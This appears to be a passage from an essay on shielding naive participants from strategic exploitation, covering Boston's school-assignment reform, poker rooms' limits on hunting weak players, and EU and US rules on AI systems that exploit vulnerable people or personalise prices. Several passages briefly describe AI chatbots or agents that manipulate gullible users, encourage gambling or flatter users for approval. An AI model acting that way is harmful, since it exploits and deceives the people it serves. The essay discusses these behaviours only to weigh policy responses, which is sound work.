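Suppose the seller of the phone would accept as little as $100 and the buyer would pay up to $200. A website asks both sides for their limits and sets the price halfway between. If both are honest, the price is $150. But if the seller claims to need $198, the price rises to $199, and the honest buyer pays $49 more. If the website instead fixes the price at $150 in advance and asks each side only whether they accept, neither can gain by lying. A novice then needs to know only whether the phone is worth $150 to them.

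The fixed price has drawbacks. Skilled buyers can no longer talk it down, and some sales that would benefit both sides fall through, such as one between a seller who needs at least $160 and a buyer who would pay $200. Someone also still has to choose a fair price, because a fixed price of $199 would be strategy-proof too.

Boston's public schools tested this idea on a large scale. From 1999 to 2005, the city assigned over 75,000 students with a method now known as the Boston mechanism. Families ranked schools, and each school had an order of priority that favoured, for example, children who lived nearby or had a sibling there. The city first considered only first choices and filled each school's seats in order of priority. It then considered the unassigned students' second choices for any remaining seats, and so on. A child with high priority at a popular school could therefore lose a seat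 there by ranking the school second.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) shows who gains from this with an example of three students and three schools with one seat each (names added). Ana's and Ben's families understand the system, while Cleo's family ranks schools in its true order of preference. Of the schools, Ash gives Ana priority over Cleo, and Birch puts Cleo first, then Ben, then Ana.

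| Student | True preferences | School under the old system | School under the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Ash | Ash |
| Ben | Birch, Cedar, Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| Cleo | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Cedar | Birch |

Ana's family sees that Ben will get Birch ahead of her, so it lists Ash first. Cleo also lists Ash first and loses to Ana. Cleo had the highest priority at Birch, but Ben has taken it by the time the city considers second choices, so Cleo gets Cedar.

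The replacement, called deferred acceptance, makes every seat provisional until the end. Each student first applies to their true favourite, so Ana and Ben apply to Birch and Cleo applies to Ash. Birch provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana. Ana then applies to Ash, which keeps her and rejects Cleo. Cleo applies to Birch, which rejects Ben because Cleo has higher priority, and Ben goes to Cedar. Students who try a popular school first lose no priority at other schools, so no family can get a better result by misstating its preferences.

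Pathak and Sönmez prove that under the old system, sincere students in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their own first choice. If the sophisticated families reach the equilibrium that is best for them, each does at least as well as under the new system. This may explain why a group of about 180 well-informed parents, who met to discuss how to rank schools, didn't welcome the reform. Its leader told a public hearing in 2005, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources".

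Better information would not have removed the problem. Pathak and Sönmez also show that a sincere student who becomes sophisticated may gain, while students who were already sophisticated can only lose or stay the same. Teaching everyone to strategise would have made the contest more even, but families would still have had to keep up with it every year.

The records show both kinds of family. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) looks for one mistake that can be identified without knowing a family's true preferences. A school is overdemanded if more students list it first than it has seats. Listing such a school second wastes the choice, because first-choice applicants have already filled it. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19%) listed overdemanded schools as their first and second choices, and 782 of them got no school on their list. If they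 had left out the second overdemanded school, 63 of those 782 would have got a school on their list. That is 0.4% of all students, but families could make many other mistakes that the records don't reveal.

Sincere families don't always lose under the old system, because a sincere student can gain at the expense of another sincere student who ranked the same school lower. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) prove in *Playing on a Level Field* that in large random markets where schools have only a few levels of priority, many sincere students may prefer the old system and many sophisticated students may prefer the new one. So the reform removed the reward for strategic skill without guaranteeing every unskilled family a better school.

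Deferred acceptance works without anyone observing how sophisticated a family is, because the district needs only the families' rankings and its own priorities. Skilled families lose the seats they used to win by strategy, as Ben did, but they also no longer have to study which schools are overdemanded. A family with an excellent AI adviser would have no strategic advantage over one that wrote down its honest preferences. But people have to trust the rule, and some participants in laboratory experiments have tried to game strategy-proof systems anyway. The method also depends on a central body that controls every seat, which a market for used phones doesn't have.

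### How poker rooms limit the hunting of weak players

An agent required to play an equilibrium strategy can still exploit people selectively if it can choose its opponents. In Kuhn poker, the simplest equilibrium strategy wins, on average, 1/9 of a chip per hand from someone who never bets and folds to every bet, and nothing from another equilibrium player. A program that seeks out the weak player earns more without changing how it plays.

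In *PokerShark*, Mazur (2009) describes finding a way, "with a little bit of work", to play only bad opponents in two-player online poker games. Other players used seating scripts, programs that look for weak players and automatically take a seat against them.

PokerStars' *Third Party Tools and Services Policy Reference Guide* (2015) banned bots, shared databases of players, and collecting hands by watching games without playing. It allowed software that showed how often an opponent had folded or raised, if the software counted only hands the user had taken part in. The software couldn't label opponents or sort them into types, so it couldn't judge who was weak, but the user could easily do so from the numbers. The guide also allowed some seating scripts, though *Report PokerStars to ban seating scripts* says the company later confirmed plans to ban them.

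PokerStars' ban on programs that calculate a Nash equilibrium while the player is logged in also stopped novices from using one as protection. The company still allowed simple charts of starting hands because it wanted beginners to have them.

Other rules removed the information that hunters need. Bodog made all its tables anonymous in 2011. Bodog (2017) explained that professionals had been buying records of other people's hands and using them against recreational players, many of whom did not know this was happening. In 2015, partypoker began to seat players at random from a single waiting list and hide opponents' names until the first hand, according to SBC News' *partypoker champions recreational poker with new developments* (2015). It also stopped players from downloading records of their hands.

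In 2020, PokerStars replaced first-come, first-served waiting lists with a weighted draw. Only people already playing at similar stakes could join. The company acknowledged that people who used the lists to target weaker players would be unhappy, according to Isle of Man Today's *PokerStars moves to protect its rookie players from predators*.

A small calculation suggests that random seating would leave most of the weak players' losses in place but spread them more widely. Suppose 100 people play Kuhn poker in pairs, with 20 playing the equilibrium strategy and 80 folding to every bet. If each strong player chooses a weak opponent, the strong players win about 2.2 chips in total when every pair plays one hand. With random pairs, some strong players meet each other, and the total falls to 1.8. The losses are also spread across all 80 weak players instead of falling on the 20 who were chosen.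 Random seating would help more if some weak players were weaker than others, since strong players who could choose their opponents would pick the weakest.

Anonymity keeps opponents from tracking a player's mistakes from one table to the next, but an observant opponent can still spot them during a single session. It also makes cheating harder to expose. Potocki (2017) recalls that regular players had used their records to uncover several large groups of colluders, and Bodog (2012) conceded that collusion was the one credible complaint about its system. Players on an anonymous site have to rely on the operator to look for collusion, because only the operator can see who regularly plays with whom.

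Neither anonymity nor random seating requires anyone to measure skill, but skilled players lose the value of their records, including those they gathered fairly. A ban on bots or seating scripts lets them keep using those records, but the operator has to detect hidden software, and evidently has to keep doing so. Card Player reported that another site, CoinPoker, banned several accounts for using seating scripts in October 2025, ten years after partypoker's changes.

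There is little good evidence on how much these measures reduced weak players' losses. Operators have mostly explained what they intended. *World without HUDs* (2014), by the poker network MPN, compared anonymous tables with ordinary ones using about 175 million hands. But players choose where to sit, and cautious or experienced players may prefer one kind of table, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of anonymity from differences between players. An operator could learn more by randomly assigning new customers to anonymous or named tables and comparing their losses.

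The operators have mixed interests too. They want recreational players to last longer, but they also collect fees from professionals who play many hands. Potocki believes this is largely why PokerStars kept allowing software that displays opponents' statistics. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents could face the same choice between its heaviest users and its most vulnerable ones.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

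The European Union has a rule aimed directly at AI systems that exploit weaker people. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system that meets three conditions:

- It exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of that person or a member of that group.
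- It causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The effect alone is enough to break the rule, so a company can't excuse itself by showing that it never intended the behaviour and that the system picked it up in training.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, and the EU's courts make the final decision on how to interpret the ban. The Commission gives the example of a system that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor neighbourhoods who are desperate for money. It accepts that temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation. It doesn't count loneliness by itself, because anyone can be lonely. Harm may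 be physical, psychological or financial, and smaller harms can add up over time.

Someone who merely bargains badly is probably not covered. Suppose an AI seller recognises a 35-year-old as a first-time buyer and charges $195 for a phone when a fair price is $150. Inexperience isn't a disability, an age or a specific economic situation, and losing $45 is hardly significant harm. The answer could change if the seller took thousands of dollars from a buyer confused by dementia, or if it exploited a buyer's debts and did enough harm.

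Article 5(1)(b) is harder to apply to the gameable users in the chatbot experiments, because it covers only weaknesses that stem from one of the listed causes. A chatbot that encourages someone's gambling may do very serious harm, but it may have singled that person out for being gullible, or even for liking red. Article 5(1)(a) might apply instead. It bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and it requires significant harm but no particular vulnerability.

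To enforce the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, an authority has to establish why a person was vulnerable, how the system changed their behaviour and how much harm followed. Exploited people may not complain, since the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* hardly noticed their disadvantage. Because the ban leaves ordinary hard bargaining alone, it barely affects skilled participants, but it also does little about everyday gaps in skill.

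### Consumer law and personalised prices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an older EU consumer law, comes closer to covering naivety. It protects groups that are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity". If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the decisions of only such a group, a court judges it by its effect on an average member of that group instead of an average consumer. The Directive covers unfair practices that are likely to lead people into a purchase or other decision they would not otherwise have made, even if the harm is not significant.

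This could cover a seller that tells credulous customers about imaginary rival buyers. It is less likely to cover one that only asks them for more money, since traders in the EU are generally free to set their prices. The Directive also refers to a clearly identifiable group, but a bargaining agent may adjust to each person without putting them in a group. And the Directive applies only to businesses that deal with consumers, so it wouldn't protect one private person from another's stronger agent.

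Another EU rule, which has applied since 2022, requires online traders to tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making, but not how much others paid. To enforce the rule, a regulator has to find out what information went into the price, but nobody has to identify which consumers are naive. The notice is probably most useful to skilled shoppers, who know how to look for a better offer. A novice may learn that the price is personal without knowing whether it is high.

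The Commission has planned a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative design and personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act does not yet protect anyone.

In the United States, New York has had a similar disclosure rule since November 2025. With some exceptions, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm must say so next to the price. The law doesn't forbid the business from charging a naive customer more, as long as it shows the notice.

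State laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, give some direct protection. New York requires operators to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person, and to have a procedure for detecting users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar crisis requirements and adds protections for users the operator knows are minors, including reminders at least every three hours to take a break. For other users, these rules mean little more than an occasional interruption.

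The laws don't stop a company from training a companion on users' approval. A reminder that the companion is a machine may not help someone who already knows this and likes its encouragement. The crisis requirements also depend on the system noticing that a user is vulnerable, so they can't work if all signs of vulnerability are hidden from it.
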